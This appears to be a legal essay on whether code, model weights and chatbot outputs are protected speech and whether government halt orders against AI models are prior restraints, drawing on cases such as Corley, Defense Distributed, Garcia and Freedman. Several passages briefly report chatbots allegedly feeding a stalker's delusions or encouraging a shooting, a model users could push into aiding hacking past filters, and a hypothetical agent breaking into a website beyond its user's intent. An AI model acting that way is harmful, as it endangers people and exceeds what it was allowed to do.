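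The judges disagreed, because the company had told customers to follow the signals without using their own judgment. "Buy" and "sell" are ordinary English words, but here they worked as triggers, and the customer passed the command along as a circuit would. A book explaining why a currency might rise would have been different, since a reader could think about the explanation and reject it.

A year later the same court considered a program that people did read, DeCSS, which unlocks encrypted DVDs. Eric Corley had posted it on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids supplying tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. A judge ordered Corley to take the program down and to stop knowingly linking to copies of it.

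In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed with Corley that code can be speech. It reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that a recipe is no less speech because it calls for an oven. But DeCSS could also unlock a DVD for someone who knew nothing about programming, and the court did not regard that capability as speech. Because Congress had targeted the capability and not any information in the code, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban. Corley lost even though copies of DeCSS were still easy to find elsewhere on the internet, just as Karn had lost despite the availability of encryption code abroad.

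The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment did not cover plain English instructions in *Vartuli* but did cover strings of digits that few people can read in *Corley*, so coverage cannot depend on the language used. Krause explains the court's approach by asking who receives the communication. A programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, while what a program communicates to its user may or may not be. Code that one programmer shows another is presumptively covered, in source or object form, because a person can learn something from it.

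The same program can play all of these roles, so after the judges in *Corley* called DeCSS speech, they still had to ask which role the government was regulating. The DMCA would have applied to DeCSS whether or not anyone ever read the code.

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, took a similar view of the DMCA in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024). Matthew Green, a computer security researcher, wanted to publish a book on getting around security systems. Andrew Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell a device for editing encrypted video, along with its code. The government had conceded earlier in the case that Green's book would be lawful, so Huang's tool was the harder problem. The two men argued that the statute restricted so much legitimate expression that the court should strike it down entirely. The judges refused, because most of what the DMCA forbids is breaking digital locks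 and supplying the means to break them. Someone whose own expression the statute burdens can still bring a narrower challenge. *Green* matters for halt orders partly because many suits against federal agencies begin in Washington, as Legion's did.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down while officials decided whether it needed an export licence. Few software cases are closer to an order withdrawing an AI model. The company eventually sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to block the restriction. The judges did not decide whether the files were speech. They reasoned that a temporary ban would harm the company only temporarily, but that files released during the lawsuit would stay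 online forever even if the government won. The government would surely make the same argument about published model weights.

The federal dispute ended in a settlement in 2018. New Jersey's attorney general then sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*. The state also made it a crime to give code for printing a gun to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged both the letter and the law. After years of argument over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, it lost in the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026.

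Krause, writing for all three judges, held that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts may not assume it does. Anyone claiming protection must show that the law burdens a particular use of the code that communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Judges should consider whether the code is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

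This approach is stricter than Martin's in *Junger*, where it was enough that programmers can express themselves in source code. Krause thinks that test would protect too much, because nearly any act can communicate something. In an example she takes from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, robbing a bank would teach an onlooker how to rob banks, but nobody has a right to do it. She also rejects the comparison between code and music, since a score has no purely functional use. She worries that if all code were speech, laws against spreading viruses and ransomware would be open to challenge.

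That last worry is weaker than it looks, because under *Junger* the government could still ban ransomware if it showed that the harm was real, which would not be difficult. Krause's comparison with aeronautical charts, which some courts have treated as products rather than publications, is also limited, because those cases were about who should pay when a defective chart causes a crash. A court can hold a mapmaker responsible for errors without deciding that officials may ban accurate maps. Her approach is better supported where a program runs without anyone learning anything from it, and even *Corley* supports it there.

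Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit because its complaint gave too little detail about its gun files, not because the court held that such files are purely functional. The company listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but did not explain which files the New Jersey law covered, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. It had declined the trial judge's offer of a chance to add these details. An AI developer in Pennsylvania, New Jersey or Delaware would now have to explain at the outset who reads its code and why.

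Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improves technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code. That is true compared with having no precedent in the circuit, but a company in Ohio can get that protection more easily.

The Supreme Court may settle the difference. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the justices to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code with further signs of expressiveness, and describes the appeals courts as split. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the Court may still decline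 the case, and the incomplete complaint gives the justices a reason to wait for a better case.

### Cryptocurrency software

Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide who paid whom, has led to disputes over both publishing code and running it. The Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash were its first against a piece of code, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority under IEEPA, which lets it block foreign property. The judges concluded that self-executing programs nobody can own or change are not property, so they did not need to decide whether the code was speech.

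Federal prosecutors separately charged one of Tornado Cash's developers, Roman Storm. In September 2024 the trial judge refused to dismiss the charges on First Amendment grounds (Decrypt, *Why Tornado Cash Co-Founder Roman Storm's Free Speech Defense Was Rejected*). A jury convicted Storm in 2025 of a money-transmitting offence but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. Storm then asked the judge to overturn the conviction, arguing among other things that the government was criminalising open-source code (Blockworks, *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial*). That request was still undecided in late August 2026, when the judge postponed a retrial on the remaining charges to April 2027 (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026).

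Storm was convicted of running an unlicensed business, not of publishing a program, so even a final ruling might have little bearing on an order that only forbids publication. It could be more relevant to hosted access, where the developer runs a service for paying customers.

### What "code is speech" decides

Whether code counts as speech mostly determines which test the government has to meet in court. It faces rational-basis review if the First Amendment does not cover the code, and intermediate or strict scrutiny if it does. The government can still win when code is speech, as it did against Karn and Corley under intermediate scrutiny. Bernstein won, but on grounds that apply to licensing schemes, and an outright ban on named software might not have the same defects.

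The judges in these cases looked at what someone was doing with the code when the government intervened, so the same program could count as speech in one use and not in another. Snuffle was expressive in a paper for other cryptographers, but a finished version inside a telephone might not have been. An order that stopped an AI laboratory from publishing its training code alongside a research paper would closely resemble the restrictions challenged in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. These cases help much less against an order to switch off a chatbot, because its customers never see any code. Published weights are harder to classify because people dispute whether they resemble source code at all.

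First Amendment coverage still matters in practice because it can force the government to produce evidence. How much evidence depends on the judge. Richey applied intermediate scrutiny in name but would not examine whether Karn's diskette could do any damage. Martin wanted proof of real harm, even in a case about national security. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, a judge following Martin would ask whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. A judge following Richey would leave that question to Lutnick.

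## Whether model weights and outputs are speech

The code cases leave open whether a developer speaks by publishing a language model's weights, and whether the text a user gets from the running model is speech and, if so, whose. A judge could answer yes to one question and no to the other, as some scholars do.

### The argument that weights are machine instructions

In early 2024 the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and a group of academics cited the source code cases to warn NTIA that courts might find controls on publishing weights unconstitutional. Rozenshtein (2024) responded in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that those cases do not extend that far.

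Rozenshtein starts by limiting the claim that code is speech. Like Krause later, he borrows from Orin Kerr, in his case the example of a padlock. Letting someone take a padlock apart may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the First Amendment covers code only when people use it much as they use prose, equations or musical notation, and when that use outweighs what the code does in a machine.

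He argues that weights fail this test because people rarely use them to tell each other anything. A developer distributes them so that a computer can run the model. He adds that people could not read the weights if they tried, and prints the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert sees only numbers in the weights, and a real model has billions of them. To learn anything from them, the expert has to run the model or analyse it with other software.

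Later that year Rozenshtein extended the argument with two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They were defending a California bill, SB 1047, that would have kept developers from releasing the largest models without safety precautions. They added the premise that no human writes the weights, because an automated training process sets them. They then applied a test the Supreme Court has used for conduct such as flag burning, which depends on whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience was likely to understand it. They concluded that weights will almost never be any human's expression.

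That test is stricter than the law now requires. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a St. Patrick's Day parade, the Supreme Court said that expression can be protected without a clear, specific message, since requiring one would leave abstract painting unprotected. Rozenshtein's original point about how people use weights does not depend on the test and is harder to answer.

### The reply that models are pure speech

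The fullest reply came from the lawyer Michel Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He argues that Rozenshtein is wrong to call weights instructions. An AI system's algorithms tell the computer what to do, and its weights are the data the algorithms work on. In a language model, those data are a statistical representation of an enormous body of human writing. People chose that writing, and the law already protects those who select and arrange the words of others. If the writing is speech and the selection is expressive, Paradis sees no reason why the weights should have less protection.

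He does not think it matters that nobody can read the result. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, but a song on a disc is still protected. He admits that a disc holds a faithful copy of one recording, whereas a model holds no single message and can produce contradictory ones, but he replies that the First Amendment covers music even though it has no literal meaning. He also thinks a model reflects a point of view, because one trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. Chinese officials audit training data for this reason.

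Paradis is persuasive about readability. The Second Circuit treated DeCSS as speech in *Corley* even in a form that few people could read, and Fletcher left open in *Bernstein* whether object code can be expressive. Comparing weights to object code therefore does not settle whether weights are speech. Paradis is less persuasive about what weights contain. Playing a disc reproduces what the musicians recorded, whereas running a model usually produces sentences that nobody wrote. His argument is also weaker for abilities that owe less to anyone's writing, which may be the ones that worry officials most. It fits a model trained on published text better than one that has learned to program partly by trial and error, and he expressly leaves out models of protein folding or the game of Go.

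Another reply is that weights are scientific data. The raw output of a DNA sequencer is just as unreadable, yet few people would let the government ban its publication without a good reason. Rozenshtein considered this objection and accepted that weights are in some sense a compressed version of the training data, but he answered that people mainly use them to run models, not to describe anything.

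That answer is weaker for interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, because they do use weights as evidence. Rozenshtein and his co-authors mention that leading specialists needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin unpacking one medium-sized model. They meant this as proof that people cannot read weights, but it also shows that people can learn from them, which was enough for Krause when one programmer shows code to another. The padlock example still has some force, because a locksmith's study of a lock does not make every sale of that lock speech. Researchers' use of weights therefore supports a claim by researchers, but not a general right to distribute weights.

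### Algorithms, weights and the state of the debate

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, but not the weights. People write the algorithms in Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses, whereas nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter. Mark and Scher compare the software to a skyscraper's plans, which communicate ideas between architects and builders but don't give the lift shafts constitutional protection. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts are harder to separate than a skyscraper's. They also suspect that a company's proprietary algorithms raise different concerns from an academic's.

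Paradis ranks the two the other way round. He treats an algorithm as a set of instructions, and courts have given the government considerable room to punish people who distribute instructions for making drugs or evading tax. He would apply intermediate scrutiny to rules about most algorithms and strict scrutiny to rules about language models. Mark and Scher disagree with him because they focus on what people do with a file, while he focuses on what went into it. The judges in *Junger*, *Corley* and *Defense Distributed* mostly considered what people do with a file, which favours Mark and Scher.

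More recent writers do not agree. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) classifies the release of weights as conduct, but treats the rights of people who read a model's answers as a separate question. The latest paper, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment safeguards either way. That is sensible advice to lawmakers, since no court decision discussed in this debate was about weights.

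### Who speaks when a chatbot answers

A chatbot's answers are easy to read, so the debate about outputs is mostly over whether they have a speaker. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggested in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that in many common cases the speaker is the model's creator. Cass Sunstein favoured the user. Other scholars thought existing law did not rule out rights for a sufficiently complex AI.

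Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), rejects all of these candidates. He argues that a chatbot's creators are not speaking through it, because they build it to be able to say almost anything, including things they know nothing about or would reject. If a user asks a chatbot for its favourite number, most of its programmers will disagree with the answer. They also cannot dictate or predict particular answers, because the model's internal rules come from training. Salib compares the creators to parents, who are not themselves speaking when their child speaks.

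In his view, users are not speaking, because they want something they have not already thought of. A person who asks someone a question does not make the answer their own speech. The model has no constitutional rights of its own. Owning the model does not give the company a speech right in its output either, because under *Citizens United* (2010) a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, and none of them is speaking.

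Salib argues that AI outputs still receive some First Amendment protection. The Amendment covers activities and tools that people need for speech, such as listening, loudspeakers and theatres, though less strongly than speech itself. He puts AI outputs in this group, to which courts apply intermediate scrutiny or something milder. In a joint article, he, Rozenshtein and Bloomfield accept that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

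The weakest step in the argument concerns users. A political candidate who gives a chatbot her policies, rejects three drafts and reads the fourth aloud is clearly expressing her own message, even if the chatbot chose the words. Mark and Scher therefore treat the model as a tool and its text as an amplified form of the user's speech. They concede that a painter controls a brush far more closely than a user controls a model, but do not think the tool's unpredictability cancels the user's message. Their theory works well for the candidate but less well for someone who asks how a virus spreads and only reads the answer, because that person has no message to send.

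### The right to receive information

A person who only reads a model's answer has to rely on the rights of listeners. The Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment protects people who receive speech as well as those who produce it. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a federal law that let the post office withhold mail that officials classed as communist propaganda. Corliss Lamont had to return a postcard confirming that he wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, before the post office would deliver it. The Court struck down the requirement because it burdened Lamont's rights as the addressee, so he did not need to show that a publisher in Beijing had rights under the US Constitution.

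Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, relies heavily on these cases. He argues that if Americans may read foreign propaganda and judge it for themselves, they may do the same with text from a machine. He also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which a bookseller had been convicted under a Los Angeles ordinance for stocking an obscene book. The Court struck down the ordinance because booksellers who were liable for every book would stock fewer, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold infers that the government cannot bypass readers' rights by restricting the AI company instead of the reader.

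The main objection is that every text in those cases had a human author. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that speech requires an intention to communicate, which language models lack. On their view, users have little or no right to receive the outputs, because a listener's right depends on there being speech. They cite *Miles v. City Council* (1983), in which a federal appeals court refused to consider the free speech rights of Blackie, a cat that could supposedly talk, because a cat is not a person. That remark concerned Blackie's rights, not his audience's, so it supports Salib's point that a model has no rights of its own but does little to rebut the argument from *Lamont*.

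Mark and Scher call listeners' rights perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting outputs, but add that hearing a tree fall does not make the crash speech. The comparison is unfair to users because a chatbot's answer often conveys an explanation or argument, and a crash conveys neither. Barthold points out that the Court has described facts as the starting point for much valuable speech, and has sometimes treated public access to information as good in itself. But other opinions of the Court describe the right to hear as merely the other half of someone's right to speak.

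Salib and Barthold agree that users have some protection but disagree mainly about how much. Under Salib's approach, the government could restrict a model that helps people build weapons if the danger were real and the rule fitted it reasonably well. Barthold would apply strict scrutiny to most rules about what a chatbot may say, because he considers them content-based. But he admits that *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) does not clearly help his position. In that case, American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist in person, and the Court acknowledged their interest but still let the government refuse him entry. This suggests that listeners' claims may be weaker when the government relies on its powers over foreigners.

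### Editorial choice and *Moody v. NetChoice*

Developers also have an argument based on their own rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered challenges to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of situations the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects, ranks and labels other people's posts, as a newspaper editor does. This explanation was not strictly necessary to the result, but the majority meant it to guide the lower courts.

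Barthold and Paradis extend the reasoning to AI. A developer chooses the training data, rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others. Barthold recalls that in early 2024 Google's image generator, Gemini, kept producing Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google because they assumed it controlled the views its system expressed, and Google soon changed the system. Some developers also write documents that set out the values a model should follow. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of these documents would raise First Amendment problems. The developer's claim to protection is much stronger for these documents because people wrote them.

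Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion in *Moody* whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform lets a language model determine which posts are hateful. Barthold replies that judges have never needed to trace each detail to a decision. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and the First Amendment protected the parade in *Hurley* even though the organisers let in many groups without editing their messages. Barthold considers it enough that someone made a choice at some stage and that the final product is expressive.

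Even if he is right, the theory helps a developer only against some halt orders. Florida and Texas wanted to change which views the platforms conveyed. An official who blocked a model for its politics would be doing much the same, and the developer could rely directly on *Moody*. The officials behind the order against Fable 5 objected instead that a user could make the model help with hacking, which Anthropic had built filters to prevent. A developer cannot easily defend an answer as its editorial choice if it tried to stop the model from giving that answer.

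### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal judge in Florida considered whether chatbot output is speech in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to chatbots that play celebrities or fictional characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after using the app for months and becoming deeply attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company for wrongful death and for selling a defective product, among other claims. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, comparing its chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Garcia replied that output is speech only if a human intended to express something, and her side also cited Blackie the cat, according to the National Constitution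 Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the suit continue. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", as quoted in AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she drew on Barrett's question about human choice. But she also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech".

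Those conclusions are hard to reconcile, because users can claim a First Amendment right to the answers only if the answers are speech in some sense. Conway left the problem for later, and the parties settled before she returned to it. Free speech groups were critical. FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory. EFF, which had represented Bernstein in the 1990s, argued in a brief that outputs can reflect the expressive choices of creators and users, and warned that without protection the government might ban chatbots that criticise it.

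*Garcia* is weak authority for a halt order. Conway was deciding whether the case could proceed, so she had to accept the mother's version of the facts, and her ruling does not bind other judges. The mother also sought compensation for one death, whereas an order stopping a model's release restricts every answer the model might have given, including the harmless ones. Conway's ruling on users' rights could be more useful to a developer, because it would let the company assert those rights without first proving that the model's output is its own speech.

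Later cases have not settled the matter. Barthold criticizes the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court for relying on Barrett's opinion in 2025, but both cases were about social media. Navaroli wrote in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (July 2026) that courts had given no definitive guidance on AI output. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, reasoning that an algorithm had produced the text and nobody was expressing a conviction. The decision is little help in predicting how an American judge would rule, because German law has no First Amendment.

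A federal court in Florida may address the question in a widow's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow answers that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court might never reach the speech question if it decides that OpenAI had no duty to warn.

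### An order against publishing weights

A company under a government order not to publish a new model's weights has a strong claim of its own if the judge accepts Paradis's view. On Rozenshtein's view it usually has none, though he allows for a developer that publishes weights to protest AI regulation. That release would be expressive conduct, like burning a draft card, and the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny if it was worried about the model's abilities rather than the protest.

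Users have a somewhat better argument. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code is not speech, because players have a right to the game. A ban on weights might likewise violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all. But most people use hosted models and never need the weights, so the argument helps mainly when nobody hosts the model or when a user has a good reason not to send material to someone else's server.

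Researchers have the strongest claim. When they alter a small model to test how it stores facts, and publish the weights with a paper so that colleagues can check the result, they are using the weights much as Bernstein used Snuffle. They could also explain who will examine the file and what can be learned from it, details that Defense Distributed left out of its complaint. But the victory might be narrow, because a judge could let researchers share the weights with other specialists and leave the ban on general publication in place. The government would insist on that distinction for a powerful model, because a file that is safe with ten laboratories may not be safe on a public website.

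### An order against a hosted chatbot

When the government suspends a hosted chatbot, the debate about weights hardly matters, because the developer was not publishing them. The best plaintiff in such a case is a user in the United States. Salib, Barthold and Conway all accept some version of the user's right to receive answers, though they disagree about nearly everything else. A customer like Legion LegalTech could add that it used the model as a tool for drafting documents. The government would point out that other chatbots were still available, but the Court in *Lamont* did not reject the reader's claim on the ground that he could read other magazines.

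The developer can bring the same claim on its users' behalf if other judges follow Conway. Its own claim to editorial freedom is less certain, except where officials object to the views in the model's outputs. A researcher who studies the chatbot's behavior has much the same right as any other user, and has better evidence of the harm the suspension causes.

An order that covers only foreigners changes this ranking. Salib notes that the First Amendment protects US citizens abroad and anyone on US territory, whatever their citizenship. Anthropic's foreign engineers in California could therefore have claimed a listener's right against Lutnick's June 2026 directive, but a Canadian programmer in Toronto could not. American users had a practical grievance but a harder case, because the directive did not forbid them to use the models. If Anthropic had managed to cut off only customers abroad, a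 First Amendment challenge would have depended on the developer's own right to speak to them. *Bernstein* supports such a right, but only if providing the models counts as speech by the developer.

### An order against an agent

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. It may search a company's files, change a program or send a payment. Agents are the hardest case for anyone who relies on the First Amendment, because much of their output goes to a machine and no person reads it. Krause and the judges in *Vartuli* denied protection to commands meant only to be carried out. Listeners' rights do not help when no person receives the output. Barthold himself would let the government regulate an AI company's cybersecurity, though not what its chatbot says.

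The user still has the best claim to speech protection, but only for part of what an agent does. A campaigner who tells an agent to write and post an article is speaking through it, and Mark and Scher count this kind of publication as the user's speech. They also warn that an agent may act far beyond what its user intended. If the campaigner's agent breaks into a newspaper's website to post the article, the break-in is not protected, even though its purpose is to publish. A security researcher is free to publish what she learns about an agent, but testing it on a live network is conduct. A developer's design choices, such as whether the agent asks before deleting a file, look more like product engineering than editing.

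The First Amendment therefore limits an order against an agent more if the order also stops a lot of speech. If the government only required a developer to disconnect a model from outside computer systems, most speech would continue and a challenge would probably fail. Lutnick restricted all of Fable 5 because of what it might do to software, so people also lost a model they used to write and to ask questions. They could argue that the government had restricted far more speech than it needed to, and Commerce would have to explain why it did not restrict only the dangerous functions.

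## When a halt order is a prior restraint

If a judge accepts that a model's weights or answers are at least partly speech, the timing of a halt order matters, because courts accept penalties imposed after speech far more readily than prior restraints. The developer will argue that the order is a prior restraint, and the government will argue that it is an ordinary safety rule for a dangerous product.

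### What counts as a prior restraint

In 1927 Jay Near helped run *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet that linked local officials to gangsters. A Minnesota law treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance (the law's text appears in Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*). A judge used the law to bar Near from publishing any such paper again.

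In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. The dissenters thought a prior restraint meant a system in which an official approves each publication beforehand, and no official had to approve Near's paper before he published it. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered that Near would now have to clear future issues with the judge or risk punishment for contempt of court. He called this "the essence of censorship", as Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* recounts. Anyone Near defamed could still sue him. Hughes allowed rare exceptions, such as reports of troop movements in wartime, according to HistoryNet's *The Constitution’s press freedom guarantor forbids gag laws*.

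The Court's modern definition of a prior restraint, from *Alexander v. United States* (1993), is an administrative or judicial order that forbids certain communications before they take place. A jury had convicted Ferris Alexander, who owned a chain of adult shops and cinemas, of obscenity and racketeering over four magazines and three videotapes. The government then took his whole business, including films that nobody had found obscene. Alexander called this a prior restraint, but a majority disagreed, because the government was punishing past crimes and he could open a new shop and sell the same films. But the majority required the forfeiture to be proportionate to the crime, according to Forfeiture Endangers American Rights' *Alexander v. United States* (1993).

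Under that definition, a government letter ordering a company to stop serving a model is a prior restraint if what the model supplies is speech, but a fine for releasing a dangerous model is not, even if it ruins the company.

### Why courts presume it invalid

Until 1695, English printers needed approval from the state or the church before they could publish, and the founders of the United States regarded freedom of the press mainly as freedom from that system. Judges today worry most that a prior restraint silences speakers before anyone has proved their speech unlawful, whereas a prosecutor must prove that before a court punishes them. Even if a publisher eventually wins, the restraint has delayed publication.

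The presumption is strong but not absolute. In 1975 a Nebraska judge barred reporters from publishing a murder suspect's confessions because he feared an unfair trial. The Supreme Court unanimously set the order aside. Chief Justice Warren Burger considered how much publicity there would be, whether milder measures would reduce the harm, and whether the ban would prevent it. The last two questions would have been awkward for the Commerce Department in June 2026, given Anthropic's new filter and its tests of other models.

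### Injunctions and licences

A judge issues an injunction against named parties, usually after hearing some evidence. A licensing scheme applies to everyone in a field and lets an official decide who gets a licence. The two also differ in whether someone who disobeys can later argue that the restriction was unconstitutional. In 1963 Martin Luther King and other ministers marched in Birmingham, Alabama, without a parade permit and in defiance of an injunction. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld their punishment for contempt without deciding whether the injunction was constitutional, because they had not challenged it in court before marching. Two years later the Court reversed Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching without a permit, because the permit law gave officials too much discretion. A developer therefore has to obey an injunction while it appeals. It could in theory ignore a licence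 requirement and argue later that the requirement was unconstitutional, though few companies would risk prison for their executives.

Courts review some injunctions against speech less strictly than the one against Near. The California Supreme Court held in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003) that only content-based injunctions count as prior restraints. The judge's order that Andrew Bunner stop posting DeCSS, the program in *Corley*, was meant to protect a trade secret, not to suppress an idea. According to Justia, courts also commonly allow early injunctions in copyright cases, and most federal appeals courts do not apply the prior restraint doctrine to advertising.

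In April 2026, California judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to suspend one man's hosted access to ChatGPT by keeping his account locked until a hearing on May 6. The man's former girlfriend said he had used the chatbot to harass her and that it had fed his delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already agreed to suspend the account, but it warned Kahn that a court order might violate the man's First Amendment rights. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media.

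Eugene Volokh shares that concern in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He accepts that an emergency ban might be justifiable for someone who has committed a crime and is seriously ill. But the man whose access was cut off was not a party to the case, and nobody at the hearing spoke for him. An order that switches off a model for everyone has the same flaw on a much larger scale, and most of the users it affects have done nothing wrong.

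### The *Freedman* safeguards

Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, deliberately showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film but prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction. The Court had accepted film licensing four years earlier, and it objected only to Maryland's procedure, under which the board could take as long as it liked and an exhibitor who was refused had to sue and persuade a judge.

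FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* lists three safeguards the Court required: a short fixed period for any restraint, prompt review by a judge, and a burden of proof on the government. Under these safeguards, a developer would submit its AI model, and the agency would have a few days or weeks, fixed by law, to approve the release or go to court. The model would stay unreleased during that time. In court, the agency would have to prove that the Constitution allows it to stop this release, and the developer would not have to prove that the model is safe. The judge would then have to rule quickly.

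Later cases give some idea of what "quickly" means. In 1968 the Court rejected Chicago's film rules, under which more than seven weeks could pass before the city went to court. In 1971 it read a customs law as giving officials 14 days to start a case over imported obscene pictures, and the courts 60 days to finish it. Those limits might be too short for AI, because a censor can watch a film in an afternoon, but testing a powerful model may take weeks and may have to start again if the developer changes the model. A court might accept a longer period if the agency could show that it needed the time, but no court has said how long.

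The Court has relaxed the rules for ordinary business licences. In a 1990 case about adult businesses in Dallas, three justices thought the city did not have to start the lawsuit, because an applicant whose livelihood depends on a licence will readily sue. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Court held that judges could review licence refusals at their normal speed if the licence depended on neutral criteria that left officials no discretion. The government would cite both cases in defence of an AI licence. A large developer has every reason to sue, but a university laboratory that wants to publish a small model might not be able to afford a lawsuit.

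### Unlimited discretion and neutral permits

Even a fast decision can be censorship if the official may refuse for any reason. Lakewood, Ohio, required newspapers to get an annual permit for newsracks on public property. The mayor could refuse, or attach any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down this power without asking whether the mayor had ever abused it. A newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year may soften its coverage of him, and nobody could prove it. *The Plain Dealer* could also sue without applying for a permit first.

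Commerce's handling of Mythos 5 had a similar weakness, because Lutnick's standard for restoring access, "appropriate safeguards", was about as open-ended as the mayor's. A developer that must meet such a standard for each new model has good reason not to criticise the official who applies it. But the Court limited *Lakewood* to licences closely connected with expression, and saw little danger of censorship in a general requirement like a building permit. The developer would therefore first have to show that releasing a model is more like distributing a newspaper than putting up a building.

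Content-neutral permit requirements face a milder rule. The Chicago Park District required a permit for any event of more than fifty people, and a group seeking to hold rallies for legalising marijuana sued after officials denied some of its applications. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court unanimously upheld the scheme without requiring the *Freedman* safeguards, because the district was managing crowds and wear on its parks and its ordinance applied equally to rallies and picnics. The Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and to let a judge review their decisions.

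### The dangerous-product reply

The government's best reply is that it is regulating what a product does and burdens speech only incidentally. It would rely on *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the draft-card case that Richey applied to encryption software. Under *O'Brien*, the rule must be within the government's power, serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher point to several software cases that the government won on similar reasoning. In one, from 2008, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, but the judge refused to dismiss the charges.

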